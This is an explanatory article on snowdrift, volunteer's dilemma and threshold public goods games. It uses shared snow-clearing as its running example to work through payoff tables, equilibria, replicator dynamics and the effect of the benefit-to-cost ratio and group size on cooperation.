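# Shared-labour and threshold public goods games on networks: how the benefit-to-cost ratio and group size shape cooperation

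## Why is clearing shared snow a dilemma, and how is it turned into a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which one person's result depends on what other people choose. The snowdrift game, one of its standard models, describes a job that benefits everyone nearby, whoever does it. The name comes from the example of clearing a snowdrift that blocks a road. Economists call the result of such work a public good, because nobody can keep it from the people who did not help. The work takes time and effort, so each person does best when somebody else does it. Biologists study the same game under the name hawk-dove, and political scientists call it chicken.

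The basic model has two people, and researchers have since extended it to larger groups and to neighbours on a network. Two quantities matter in nearly every version. The benefit-to-cost ratio is what each person gains from the finished job divided by what the work costs, and the group size is the number of people who share one job.

### Two drivers

A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers heading home in opposite directions. Each can get out and shovel or stay in the car. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2008) give the usual payoffs in *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and the work of clearing the drift costs c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck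 and get 0.

With b = 4 and c = 2, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, one driver's payoffs look like this:

| | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 3 | 2 |
| Stay in the car | 4 | 0 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver shovels, staying in the car gives a payoff of 4 and helping gives 3. If the other driver stays in the car, shovelling gives 2 and waiting gives 0.

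This makes one shoveller a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. If the lone shoveller stopped, their payoff would drop from 2 to 0, and if the idle driver joined in, theirs would drop from 4 to 3. There are two such equilibria, one for each driver. Each driver prefers the one in which the other shovels, and the payoffs don't determine which of them will do it.

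There is a third equilibrium, in which each driver uses a mixed strategy, meaning one that assigns a probability to each choice. Suppose each driver shovels with probability 2/3. Shovelling then earns 3 two times out of three and 2 otherwise, an average of 8/3. Staying in the car earns 4 two times out of three and nothing otherwise, which also averages 8/3, so neither driver can do better by changing their own odds. Both would earn 3 if they always shovelled, but they average less here because one time in nine both wait and nobody digs.

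Whether the snowdrift game is a "social dilemma" depends on the definition. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, use the term for games whose only equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than they could be. The snowdrift game doesn't qualify, because its two equilibria with a single shoveller waste nothing. The drivers' payoffs add up to 6 whether one digs or both do. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, require only that a game have at least one equilibrium that some other outcome would improve on for everybody. The snowdrift game's mixed equilibrium meets that condition. The second definition fits the practical worry better, because two strangers in a blizzard have no agreed way to pick the shoveller and may both wait.

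In *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, Fontanari and Santos (2024) point out that the mixed outcome is stable only if the drivers are in identical positions and do not choose one after the other. If they do choose in turn, the stable outcomes are those in which only one driver shovels.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the literature, a cooperator (or contributor) does a share of the work and a defector (or non-contributor) does none. Four letters denote the payoffs. T (temptation) goes to a non-contributor whose partner contributes, R (reward) to each of two contributors, S (sucker's payoff) to a lone contributor, and P (punishment) to each of two non-contributors. In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P.

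If the drift grows, clearing it can cost more than getting home is worth to one driver but less than it is worth to the two together. With b = 4 and c = 6, two shovellers get 1 each, a lone shoveller gets −2, the idle partner of a shoveller gets 4, and two idle drivers get 0. S has fallen below P, so the order is T > R > P > S. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation. Staying in the car is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so both stay and get nothing, although both would have done better by sharing the work. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, give the range for this game as c between b and 2b. If c is the cost of the whole job, the two drivers face a snowdrift game when b/c is above 1 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, the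 job is not worth doing even with the work split.

Many papers write the prisoner's dilemma differently. In what Iyer and Killingback call the donation game, each person can pay a cost c of their own to give the other a benefit b, as when two people with different rare blood factors can each donate to the other. Each person gets b − c if both donate and 0 if neither does. If only one donates, the donor gets −c and the recipient gets b. Because contributors gain nothing from their own contribution, no value of b/c makes giving the better choice in a single encounter. In the snowdrift game, a high ratio can favour clearing the road because the person who clears it also gets to use it.

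In the stag hunt, a game about trust, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The 2024 paper *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments* describes the trade-off for larger groups, where hunting hare brings a reasonable reward regardless of what the others do, but hunting stag is risky. A snowdrift turns into a stag hunt if it is too deep for one person to clear. With b = 4 and c = 2 as before, suppose the road opens only if both drivers dig, and a driver who digs alone wastes half the total effort. Two diggers then get 3 each, a lone digger gets −1, and a driver who doesn't dig gets 0. Each driver's best choice is now to do whatever the other does.

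| Game | Both contribute | Lone contributor | Idle partner of a contributor | Neither contributes | Best choice | Stable outcomes without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift (b = 4, c = 2) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | the opposite of the other's | exactly one contributes |
| Prisoner's dilemma (b = 4, c = 6) | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | never contribute | nobody contributes |
| Stag hunt (b = 4, c = 2, two needed) | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | the same as the other's | both or neither |

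### From two drivers to a street

Zheng and colleagues extended the snowdrift game to a group of N people. If n of them contribute, each contributor gets b − c/n, and each non-contributor gets b as long as n is at least 1. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. Their examples are a bridge or school that serves a small remote community and a student common room that needs regular cleaning. Take five households on one street with the same numbers as before, b = 4 and c = 2. Each digging household gets 2 if it digs alone, 3 if two dig, and 3.6 if all five dig. A household that stays indoors while anyone digs gets 4. A household therefore does better by digging only if none of the other four will, so there are five equilibria in which no household randomizes, each with a different household digging alone.

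The street cannot be treated as a collection of two-person games, because in such a collection each extra contributor among the others adds the same amount to a person's payoff. On the street, a second digger saves the first 1 unit of work, a third digger saves each of them 1/3 of a unit, and later ones save less still. Perc and colleagues stress that group games in general do not reduce to sums of pairwise games.

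Real jobs differ from this street in several ways, and three modelling decisions account for most of the differences between published results.

The threshold M is the smallest number of contributors that gets the job done, which is 1 on the street above. *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* considers a 2021 version in which so much snow has fallen that several people must dig or the road stays shut. Economists also use the names "participation games", "discrete public-good games" and "step-level public good games" for games with a threshold. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* applies them to predators that need a minimum number of hunters to encircle their prey. A threshold makes some people pivotal, meaning their contribution decides whether the job gets done. If a street needs three diggers, a household is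 pivotal when exactly two others are digging. With only one other digger, its effort is wasted, and with three others, the road will open anyway.

The cost may be shared or fixed. Shovelling has a shared cost, because each person does less when more people help. Ringing the council to ask for a plough has a fixed cost, because each call takes the same few minutes however many others ring. The game with a fixed cost and a threshold of 1 is the volunteer's dilemma. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* (Broom, Pattni and Rychtář, 2018) compares it with the snowdrift game. In both games, the best choice is to contribute only if nobody else does, but the temptation to drop out differs. With four contributors, dropping out saves 2 if each bears a fixed cost of 2, but only 0.5 if they share a total cost of 2. The symbol c is the cost of the whole job when the cost is shared, and the cost to each contributor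 when it is fixed.

A game with a threshold must also specify what diggers lose when too few people turn up. In *Exerting Control*, those who dig split the full cost of the job even if the road stays shut. In Broom and colleagues' model, each digger bears only the share they would have borne if the group had just reached the threshold. If the job costs 6 and needs three people, a household that goes out first and ends up digging alone loses 6 under the first rule but only 2 under the second.

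The benefit can also grow with each contribution, and the standard model for this is the linear public goods game. Each contributor puts a fixed amount, say 1, into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by a synergy factor, r, and divides it equally among all N members, whether they contributed or not. With five members and r = 3, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to every member, including the giver, so giving loses 0.4 whatever the others do. If all five give, each gains 2, but a member who holds back while the other four give gains 2.4. Whenever r lies between 1 and N, everyone does better if all give than if none do, but each person does better still by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma for N people, and Zheng and colleagues note that it becomes the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when N = 2.

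In the linear game nobody is pivotal, whereas in an all-or-nothing job one person's work can either secure the whole benefit for everybody or make no difference. Clearing snow falls between the two, because ten people open a road sooner than one, and the road is worth more the earlier it opens. Some models use an S-shaped benefit curve for such cases. Perc and colleagues describe one with adjustable steepness, which becomes a pure threshold when the steepness is infinite and leaves the benefit unaffected by contributions when it is zero.

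The combinations of these choices have names. In the table, n is the number of contributors in a group of N.

| Game | Contributors needed | What each contributor pays | What every member gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 1 | c (one contributor's cost) | b |
| N-person snowdrift game | 1 | c/n (c is the whole job's cost) | b |
| Threshold volunteer's dilemma | M | c, even if the group falls short | b if n reaches M, otherwise 0 |
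| Threshold snowdrift game, as in Broom and colleagues | M | c/n if n reaches M, otherwise c/M | b if n reaches M, otherwise 0 |
| N-person stag hunt | M | c, even if the group falls short | r × n × c/N if n reaches M, otherwise 0 |
| Linear public goods game | no threshold | c | r × n × c/N |

### Random groups, imitation and networks

A Nash equilibrium shows which outcomes would last but not how people reach them. It also relies on strong assumptions about how carefully people calculate. Evolutionary game theory relaxes these assumptions. In its models, people start with some habit, see how well it works, and copy those who do better.

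The simplest setting is a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random. If groups of five are drawn from a city of 10,000 people where 30 per cent always shovel, each of the other four members of a person's group is a shoveller with probability 0.3. The chance that none of them will dig is therefore 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Theorists usually assume an infinite population, which removes the effects of luck in who meets whom.

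Replicator dynamics describes how habits change in such a population. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is the share of contributors, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of contributors and non-contributors, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Fontanari and Santos derive this equation from imitation. A randomly chosen person compares payoffs with another and, if the other earned more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. Zheng and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their simulations, setting the probability to the payoff difference divided by b. When b = 4, someone who earned 2 copies someone who earned 4 with probability 1/2.

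In the two-driver game, if a share x of all drivers shovel, a shoveller earns 2 + x on average and a non-shoveller earns 4x. At x = 0.5 shovellers earn more, 2.5 to 2, so their share grows. At x = 0.9 they earn less, 2.9 to 3.6, so it shrinks. The share settles at two thirds, where the payoffs are equal. The mixed strategy gives the same number, but here it means that two thirds of drivers always shovel and the rest never do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of contributors falls to zero from any mixed starting point. The deep drift that needs two people has a tipping point instead. Shovellers earn 4x − 1 there and non-shovellers earn nothing, so shovelling dies out if fewer than a quarter of drivers shovel at the start and spreads to everyone if more do.

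People shovel snow with their neighbours, and a network represents who those neighbours are. Each person is a point linked to some of the others. The number of links a person has is their degree, k, so k = 4 on a square grid where everyone has a neighbour on each of four sides. Clustering measures how often two neighbours of one person are also neighbours of each other. This never happens on that square grid but is common on a grid built from triangles. People on a network also tend to imitate their neighbours rather than just anyone in the population, so people with the same habit can form local patches. Depending on the game and the network, this can raise or lower the number of contributors.

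In most network studies of group games, each person hosts one group, made up of themselves and all their neighbours, and joins the groups that their neighbours host. Someone with k neighbours therefore plays in k + 1 groups, and their payoff is the total from all of them. For example, if houses A, B, C, D, E and so on stand in that order around a circular close, each has a neighbour on either side. House C then plays in three groups of three: its own, with B and D; B's, with A and B; and D's, with D and E.

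Under this convention, House C shares a group with A and with E, neither of which is its neighbour. Perc and colleagues describe such joint memberships as effective links between unconnected people. A host with k neighbours has a group of k + 1, so a modeller who gives everyone more neighbours also makes every group larger. A person normally makes one choice for all their groups, digging in every one or in none.

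When some people in a network have many more neighbours than others, the modeller must also choose whether contributors pay the full cost in every group or divide one fixed cost among their groups. Someone with nine neighbours belongs to ten groups, so they pay ten times the unit cost under the first rule and the unit cost once under the second. Perc and colleagues report that this choice has large effects in such networks.

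### Converting the ratios

The benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is the easiest to read, since a higher number means a better deal. Many papers use its inverse, c/b. Others use r = c/(2b − c), which comes from rescaling the two drivers' payoffs so that each gets 1 when both shovel. If only one shovels, the idle driver then gets 1 + r and the shoveller gets 1 − r, so r alone describes the whole game. In terms of b/c, r = 1/(2b/c − 1), which gives b/c = (1 + r)/(2r). In the table, c is the cost of the whole job.

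| b/c | c/b | c/(2b − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Both converted ratios run from 0 to 1 across the snowdrift range, so they are easy to confuse. A value of 0.5 means b/c = 2 on the first scale and b/c = 1.5 on the second.

The symbol r has different definitions in different papers. Zheng and colleagues and Fontanari and Santos use r for c/b. An experimental paper, *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013), uses it for c/(2b − c), as does *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025). *Social dilemma alleviated by sharing the gains with immediate neighbors* (2014) uses r for c/(2b − c) in the snowdrift game and for c/(b − c) in the prisoner's dilemma, where c is one contributor's own cost.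 Szabó and Fáth use r for the probability of contributing in the mixed equilibrium, which is 2/3 for the two drivers with b/c = 2. In the linear public goods game, r is the synergy factor, so a higher r makes contributing more attractive, whereas it makes contributing less attractive in papers where r is a cost divided by a benefit.

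## When one person can do the job, how likely is anyone to do it?

Five identical households face a job that any one of them can do alone. If the job is worth twice its cost, the chance that nobody does it is about 42 per cent when every contributor pays the full cost, and about 22 per cent when contributors split it. If the job is worth ten times its cost, these chances fall to about 6 and 1.5 per cent.

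### Every contributor pays the full cost

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the fixed-cost game of the same name, which the residents of a street play when one phone call to the council is enough to bring a snowplough.

If the households are alike, cannot consult each other, and each abstain with the same probability q, we can derive the equilibrium value of q for any group size N.

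A household that calls gets b − c for certain. A household that abstains gets b unless all the other N − 1 households abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so it averages b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal. If calling paid more, every household would call, and each could then gain by leaving it to the others. If abstaining paid more, nobody would call, and each could then gain by picking up the phone. Equal payoffs mean that

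b − c = b − b × q^(N−1),

and therefore

c = b × q^(N−1).

The cost of helping equals the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else helps. Dividing by b and taking the root gives the probability of abstaining:

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody calls when all N abstain, which has probability q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

With five households and b/c = 2, q is the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.841. Each household calls about 16 per cent of the time, and nobody calls 42 per cent of the time. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, give the same figures for five victims of a theft, any one of whom can pay to get everyone's money back. They add that exactly one person acts about 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 18 per cent of cases, two or more people act and all but one waste their effort.

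With b/c = 10, q falls to about 0.562, so each household calls with a probability of 44 per cent, and nobody calls about 6 per cent of the time.

In this equilibrium, calling and abstaining have the same expected payoff, so every household averages b − c. With b = 4 and c = 2 that is 2, which any household could guarantee by always calling. If the households took turns, with exactly one calling each time, they would average 3.6. The shortfall of 1.6 is four fifths of c, however large b becomes. At b = 4, about 95 per cent of it comes from snow that nobody reports and the rest from duplicate calls. At b = 20, the share from duplicate calls rises to nearly a third.

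Diekmann considered superrationality as a way out, in which identical people expect each other to reach the same conclusion and so choose the probability that is best if everybody uses it. For five households with b = 4 and c = 2, that means calling with a probability of 44 per cent, which raises the average payoff from 2 to 2.9. But this isn't an equilibrium. When the other four each call that often, there is only a 10 per cent chance that none of them does, so a household gets 3.6 on average by not calling and 2 by calling.

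### Contributors split the work

Shovelling fits the shared-cost game of Zheng and colleagues, in which each of n contributors gets b − c/n. Weesie and Franzen analysed the same game about a decade earlier in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998), so sociologists call it the volunteer's dilemma with cost sharing and physicists call it the N-person snowdrift game.

Zheng and colleagues worked out what happens in a well-mixed population in which a share x of people contribute. A non-contributor gets b unless the other N − 1 members of the group are all non-contributors too, so the average payoff is

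f_D = b[1 − (1 − x)^(N−1)].

A contributor always gets b, but the cost depends on how many others turn up. A short argument gives its average. Between them, the members of a group pay c whenever the group has at least one contributor, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^N. Averaged over all N members, that is c[1 − (1 − x)^N]/N each. Only contributors pay, and they are a share x of the population, so the average contributor pays 1/x times that amount:

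f_C = b − c[1 − (1 − x)^N]/(Nx).

Fontanari and Santos give both payoffs in this form. Setting them equal, multiplying by Nx/b and moving everything to one side gives the equation of Zheng and colleagues:

(c/b)(1 − x)^N + Nx(1 − x)^(N−1) − c/b = 0.

The middle term, Nx(1 − x)^(N−1), is the chance that a group has exactly one contributor. The other two terms add up to −c/b times the chance that it has at least one. The equation therefore holds only when a fraction c/b of the groups that get the job done have a lone contributor. For example, a single household does all the work on half of the cleared streets when b/c = 2, and on a tenth of them when b/c = 10.

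For five households, x has no convenient formula, but the equation can be solved by trial. At b/c = 2 it reduces to (1 − x)^4 × (1 + 9x) = 1, so about 26 per cent of people contribute (x ≈ 0.26). The probability that nobody in a group of five contributes is 0.74^5, or 22 per cent. At b/c = 10 the equation becomes (1 − x)^4 × (1 + 49x) = 1. About 57 per cent of people then contribute (x ≈ 0.57), and the probability that nobody does falls to 1.5 per cent.

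The derivation assumes an infinite population. Zheng and colleagues also simulated 2,000 agents who met in random groups and copied agents with higher payoffs. They ran the simulation 100 times for 100,000 steps each, with groups of two, three, five and ten. The average share of contributors agreed well with the equation.

Sharing the cost also raises the equilibrium payoff. The group's total payoff is Nb − c however many households dig, and zero if nobody does. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024) use this in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* to calculate the average payoff in the ordinary game before they turn to a quantum version. For five households with b = 4 and c = 2, each household gets an average of 3.6 if anyone digs. The probability of that is 0.78, so the expected payoff is about 2.8. Under a fixed cost it was 2, which a household could guarantee itself by digging. Weesie and Franzen cite the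 game theorist John Harsanyi for the view that rational people should volunteer when the equilibrium pays no more than they could guarantee themselves. His argument has less force when contributors share the cost, because the equilibrium then pays more than the guaranteed 2.

### Why the mixture lasts

If nobody in the population contributes, or everybody does, there is no other behaviour to copy, so either state can persist until someone tries the alternative. Fontanari and Santos show that neither state survives such a trial. If nobody digs, a newcomer who digs alone gets b − c while the rest of the population gets nothing, so digging spreads. If everybody digs, a household that stops saves c/N and still has a clear road, so idleness spreads.

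Between these extremes the share of diggers moves towards the equilibrium from both sides. Suppose again that b = 4 and c = 2, with five households to a group. If only 10 per cent of people dig, diggers average about 2.4 and the others 1.4, so digging becomes more common. If half of them dig, diggers average 3.2 and the others 3.75, so it becomes rarer. The share settles at 26 per cent. Weesie and Franzen proved that the two payoffs are equal at only one share of diggers, for any group size and any b greater than c. The population therefore has no tipping point and reaches the same share from any mixed start.

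*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* expresses the gain from contributing as the chance of being pivotal times the benefit, minus the cost. In the volunteer's dilemma, where the threshold is 1, a person is pivotal when nobody else in the group contributes. That chance shrinks as contributors become more common, so the gain turns negative once there are too many of them. This keeps the mix of contributors and non-contributors stable.

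### What a higher ratio changes

The benefit-to-cost ratio strongly affects cooperation in both games. The table gives the equilibrium for groups of five, where c is each contributor's cost in the fixed-cost columns and the cost of the whole job in the shared-cost columns.

| b/c | Fixed cost: each person contributes | Fixed cost: nobody does | Shared cost: each person contributes | Shared cost: nobody does |
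|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5% | 76% | 10% | 59% |
| 2 | 16% | 42% | 26% | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 46% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 44% | 5.6% | 57% | 1.5% |

In *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009) find the same steady rise in the shared-cost game, which they describe as N drivers meeting at a crossroads.

People contribute more at a higher ratio because acting is worthwhile even when they are less likely to be needed. Under a fixed cost, a household is indifferent between calling and not calling when the chance that nobody else calls equals c/b. At b/c = 2, it will call only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that none of the other four will. At b/c = 10, a 10 per cent chance is enough, so contributions rise until each household can be 90 per cent sure that somebody else will call.

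When diggers share the cost, a higher benefit-to-cost ratio encourages digging in two ways. The benefit is larger relative to the cost of the whole job, and each digger expects to do less of the work because more people turn out. At b/c = 2, a household that digs expects to bear about 60 per cent of the total cost, and it is willing to dig if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that nobody else will. At b/c = 10, it expects to bear about 35 per cent of the cost, and a 3.5 per cent chance is enough.

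Sharing the cost always raises the probability that a person contributes. Weesie and Franzen show that it nearly doubles this probability when b is barely above c, and that the probabilities in the two games converge when b is very large. The proportional reduction in the risk of failure, however, grows with b/c. For five households, sharing cuts the chance that nobody acts by nearly half at b/c = 2 and by almost three quarters at b/c = 10.

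No finite benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) makes it certain that someone will do the job in either game. For a 90 per cent chance that someone in a group of five acts, b/c has to be about 6.3 if the cost is fixed and 3.1 if it is shared. For a 99 per cent chance, it has to be about 40 and 13. Sharing the cost does not remove the risk that no one acts, because a household's help is needed only when no one else digs, and then it pays the whole cost.

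Neighbours can also share a job by drawing lots. Everyone willing to dig enters the draw, and the person drawn does all the work. Weesie and Franzen show that if people care only about their average payoff, the lottery has the same equilibrium as dividing the work. If people dislike risk, fewer volunteer for the lottery, because each might have to clear the whole street alone.

### When everyone knows who will dig

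The figures above depend on people being identical, choosing once, not talking and having no assigned roles. In the unequal equilibria, one particular person always acts and the rest never do, so the job always gets done but that person bears the whole cost.

Such an arrangement cannot develop in a well-mixed population, where groups form at random each time and nobody has a regular place in them. Neighbours on a real street can develop one if they have some way of settling who digs. Diekmann argued that the volunteer's dilemma has a definite rational solution only if people can communicate freely. An agreement that one household will dig needs no enforcement, because that household would be worse off if it backed out while the others kept to the agreement.

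A difference between the neighbours can settle who clears the street, as an agreement would. Suppose that one of the five owns a snow blower and can do the job with less effort than the rest. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, worked out a similar case in which the job is worth 100 to everyone and costs one person 40 and the other four 50 each. If all five randomize, the person with the lowest cost acts with a probability of only about 0.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for each of the others, because each person's probability of acting has to keep the *other* people indifferent. The four with the higher cost are indifferent only if there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody else will act, so the person with the lowest cost must almost always abstain. Diekmann thought this an unlikely description of real behaviour, since it implies that when three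 bystanders see someone drowning, the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

Przepiorka and Diekmann point out that this mixture is not evolutionarily stable when people differ. In the stable outcome, the person with the lowest cost always acts and the others never do. If only one person on a street owns a snow blower, that person should therefore clear the snow every time.

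Neighbours also face the same job every winter. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (Amir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that sufficiently patient people who play the shared-cost game indefinitely can sustain an arrangement with any number of volunteers, if one lapse ends it for good. A single volunteer needs no patience, since digging alone is already an equilibrium of the one-off game. Two volunteers need the most patience and larger teams need less, because a household that drops out of a pair saves half the cost of the job, whereas one that drops out of a team of five saves only a fifth. In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, an experiment with pairs of players, most pairs took turns when both had the same cost.

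Some people would also rather do a good deed themselves than leave it to someone else. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, classified between 15 and 36 per cent of their subjects this way, depending on what helping cost and whether helpers got public recognition. A random group of five would include at least one such person 56 per cent of the time at the lower figure and 89 per cent at the higher one.

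## What changes when several people are needed?

Some snowfalls are too heavy for one household to clear. If a street of five households needs three diggers, a household that goes out alone wears itself out and the road stays blocked. Everyone can then keep staying indoors, because no household has a reason to dig alone. This never happens when one digger is enough.

### The chance of being pivotal

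We start with the fixed-cost game, where c is one contributor's cost. An open road is worth b = 4 to each of the five households, and a morning's digging costs each digger c = 1 whether or not the road opens. A household's payoff depends on how many of the other four dig.

| Other households digging | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
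| Gain from digging | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

Digging pays only if exactly two others dig, because only then is the household pivotal. If each of the others digs with probability p, the chance of this is 6p²(1 − p)², where 6 is the number of ways to pick two households out of four. In a mixed equilibrium households must be indifferent between digging and staying in, so this chance multiplied by b has to equal c. For any group size N and threshold M the condition is

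C(N−1, M−1) × p^(M−1) × (1 − p)^(N−M) = c/b,

where C(N−1, M−1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from the other N − 1.

The game comes from economics, where Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed fixed contributions to a project that goes ahead only if enough people pay. Biologists, including Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006) in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, reached the same condition through replicator dynamics, with p as the share of contributors in a well-mixed population. Bach and colleagues had group foraging in mind. When one contributor is enough (M = 1), the condition reduces to the equation for the volunteer's dilemma.

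The left side of the condition has a ceiling. With a threshold of three in a group of five, it is zero if nobody digs and zero if everybody does, and it peaks at p = 1/2, where it equals 6/16, or 0.375. Even in the most favourable population, then, a household is pivotal only 37.5 per cent of the time. Digging can pay for itself only if c/b is no more than 0.375, which means a b/c of at least 2.67. This is the critical ratio in the sense of the lowest b/c at which a mixed equilibrium exists. Below it, digging loses on average whatever the others do, and contributors die out. The peak always lies at p = (M−1)/(N−1), and Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs*, give the resulting formula for the largest workable c/b:

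C(N−1, M−1) × [(M−1)/(N−1)]^(M−1) × [(N−M)/(N−1)]^(N−M).

The same logic applies to more complex games. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), a group can protect itself against a shared loss, but only if M members pay for the protection. Paying benefits a member only if their payment completes the quorum, and only to the extent that the group was at risk.

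### A tipping point

At b/c = 4 the condition for the street is 6p²(1 − p)² = 1/4. Taking square roots gives p(1 − p) ≈ 0.204, so p ≈ 0.29 or p ≈ 0.71. The point p = 0 is always an equilibrium too, because a lone digger only loses. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, therefore count three equilibria in which everyone behaves alike.

The lower of the two mixed equilibria is unstable and the upper one is stable. Suppose 25 per cent of the population dig. A household is then pivotal about 21 per cent of the time, so its digging brings it 0.84 on average and costs 1, and people who copy higher earners stop digging. The average return falls to 0.61 when 20 per cent dig and 0.19 when 10 per cent do, so the share keeps shrinking until nobody digs. If 30 per cent dig at first, the return is 1.06 and the share grows until it reaches 71 per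 cent. Above that share, the others usually manage without any given household, so it is pivotal too rarely to gain from digging.

The tipping point is 29 per cent of households digging, and the stable level is 71 per cent. At the stable level, an average of 3.6 households in a group of five dig, and the road opens about 86 per cent of the time. In the other 14 per cent of cases, one or two households usually dig without getting the road open. If 35 per cent of people dig at the start in one city and 25 per cent in an otherwise identical city, the first can therefore end up with 71 per cent digging and the second with none. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, the benefit-to-cost ratio and the group size alone determine the outcome.

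Bach and colleagues call the lower equilibrium a barrier to introducing cooperation where nobody yet cooperates. A higher benefit-to-cost ratio lowers the barrier but does not remove it. At b/c = 10 the tipping point is 15 per cent and the stable level is 85 per cent, yet a single newcomer who digs among idlers still loses the whole cost. A population of idlers is in a defection trap, a term from the title of *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013).

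Contributions also collapse suddenly when the ratio falls, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma they decline gradually as b/c drops towards 1. With a threshold of three, the stable level and the tipping point move towards each other as b/c drops, meet at 50 per cent when it reaches 2.67, and disappear below that. At b/c = 2.7 they are at 54 and 46 per cent, so one bad winter could push the population below the tipping point. De Jaegher, in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, adds that if the cost rises briefly and digging dies out, bringing the cost back down does not revive it.

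Chance also matters when the population is small. Souza and colleagues show that a finite population in which nobody ever tries anything new must end with either everyone or nobody contributing. Until then, selection still pushes it towards the stable level of contribution.

### Assigned roles and refunds

Neighbours who can assign roles avoid the tipping point. Palfrey and Rosenthal show that an outcome with exactly M contributors is also an equilibrium. Each digger is pivotal, so none gains by stopping, and the others gain nothing by joining because the road is already clear. On a street of five that needs three diggers, there are ten ways to choose the three. The average payoff is then 3.4, compared with 2.7 at the stable mixture, because there are never too few or too many diggers.

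Labour spent shovelling can't be refunded, but a street that hires a plough can collect pledges and charge people only if enough of them sign up. Signing up then costs nothing if too few others do, so the −1 entries on the left of the table's last row become zeros. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows that with refunds the tipping point disappears and a single stable mixture remains, as long as the threshold is below the group size. At b/c = 4 on the same street, 73 per cent of people sign up whatever mixture the population starts from. The effect looks much smaller in the laboratory, where *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly.

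### Thresholds from one to five

The table shows how the fixed-cost game changes as the threshold rises in a group of five. Each contributor's cost is c, and the last three columns are for b/c = 4.

| Threshold M | Critical b/c | Tipping point | Stable share of contributors | Job gets done at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 29% | 82% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 8% | 50% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.67 | 29% | 71% | 86% |
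| 4 | 2.37 | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The critical ratio is highest for thresholds in the middle. A threshold of four is easier to sustain than a threshold of three, even though people expect cooperation to get harder as a job needs more hands. De Jaegher explains this with an urn of black and white balls. A few draws from an urn that is nearly all white will very likely come out nearly all white, but draws from a half-white urn often fail to split exactly in half. Similarly, if the job needs all five households and the other four always dig, the fifth is certain to be pivotal. If it needs three, the chance that exactly two others dig is at most 37.5 per cent in any population.

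In a group of five with b/c = 2.5, nobody contributes when the job needs three people, but contributors last at every other threshold. The stable mixture gets the job done 68 per cent of the time with a threshold of one, 52 per cent with two, 77 per cent with four and 100 per cent with five. When b/c is below 2.37, contributors last only if the job needs one person or everybody.

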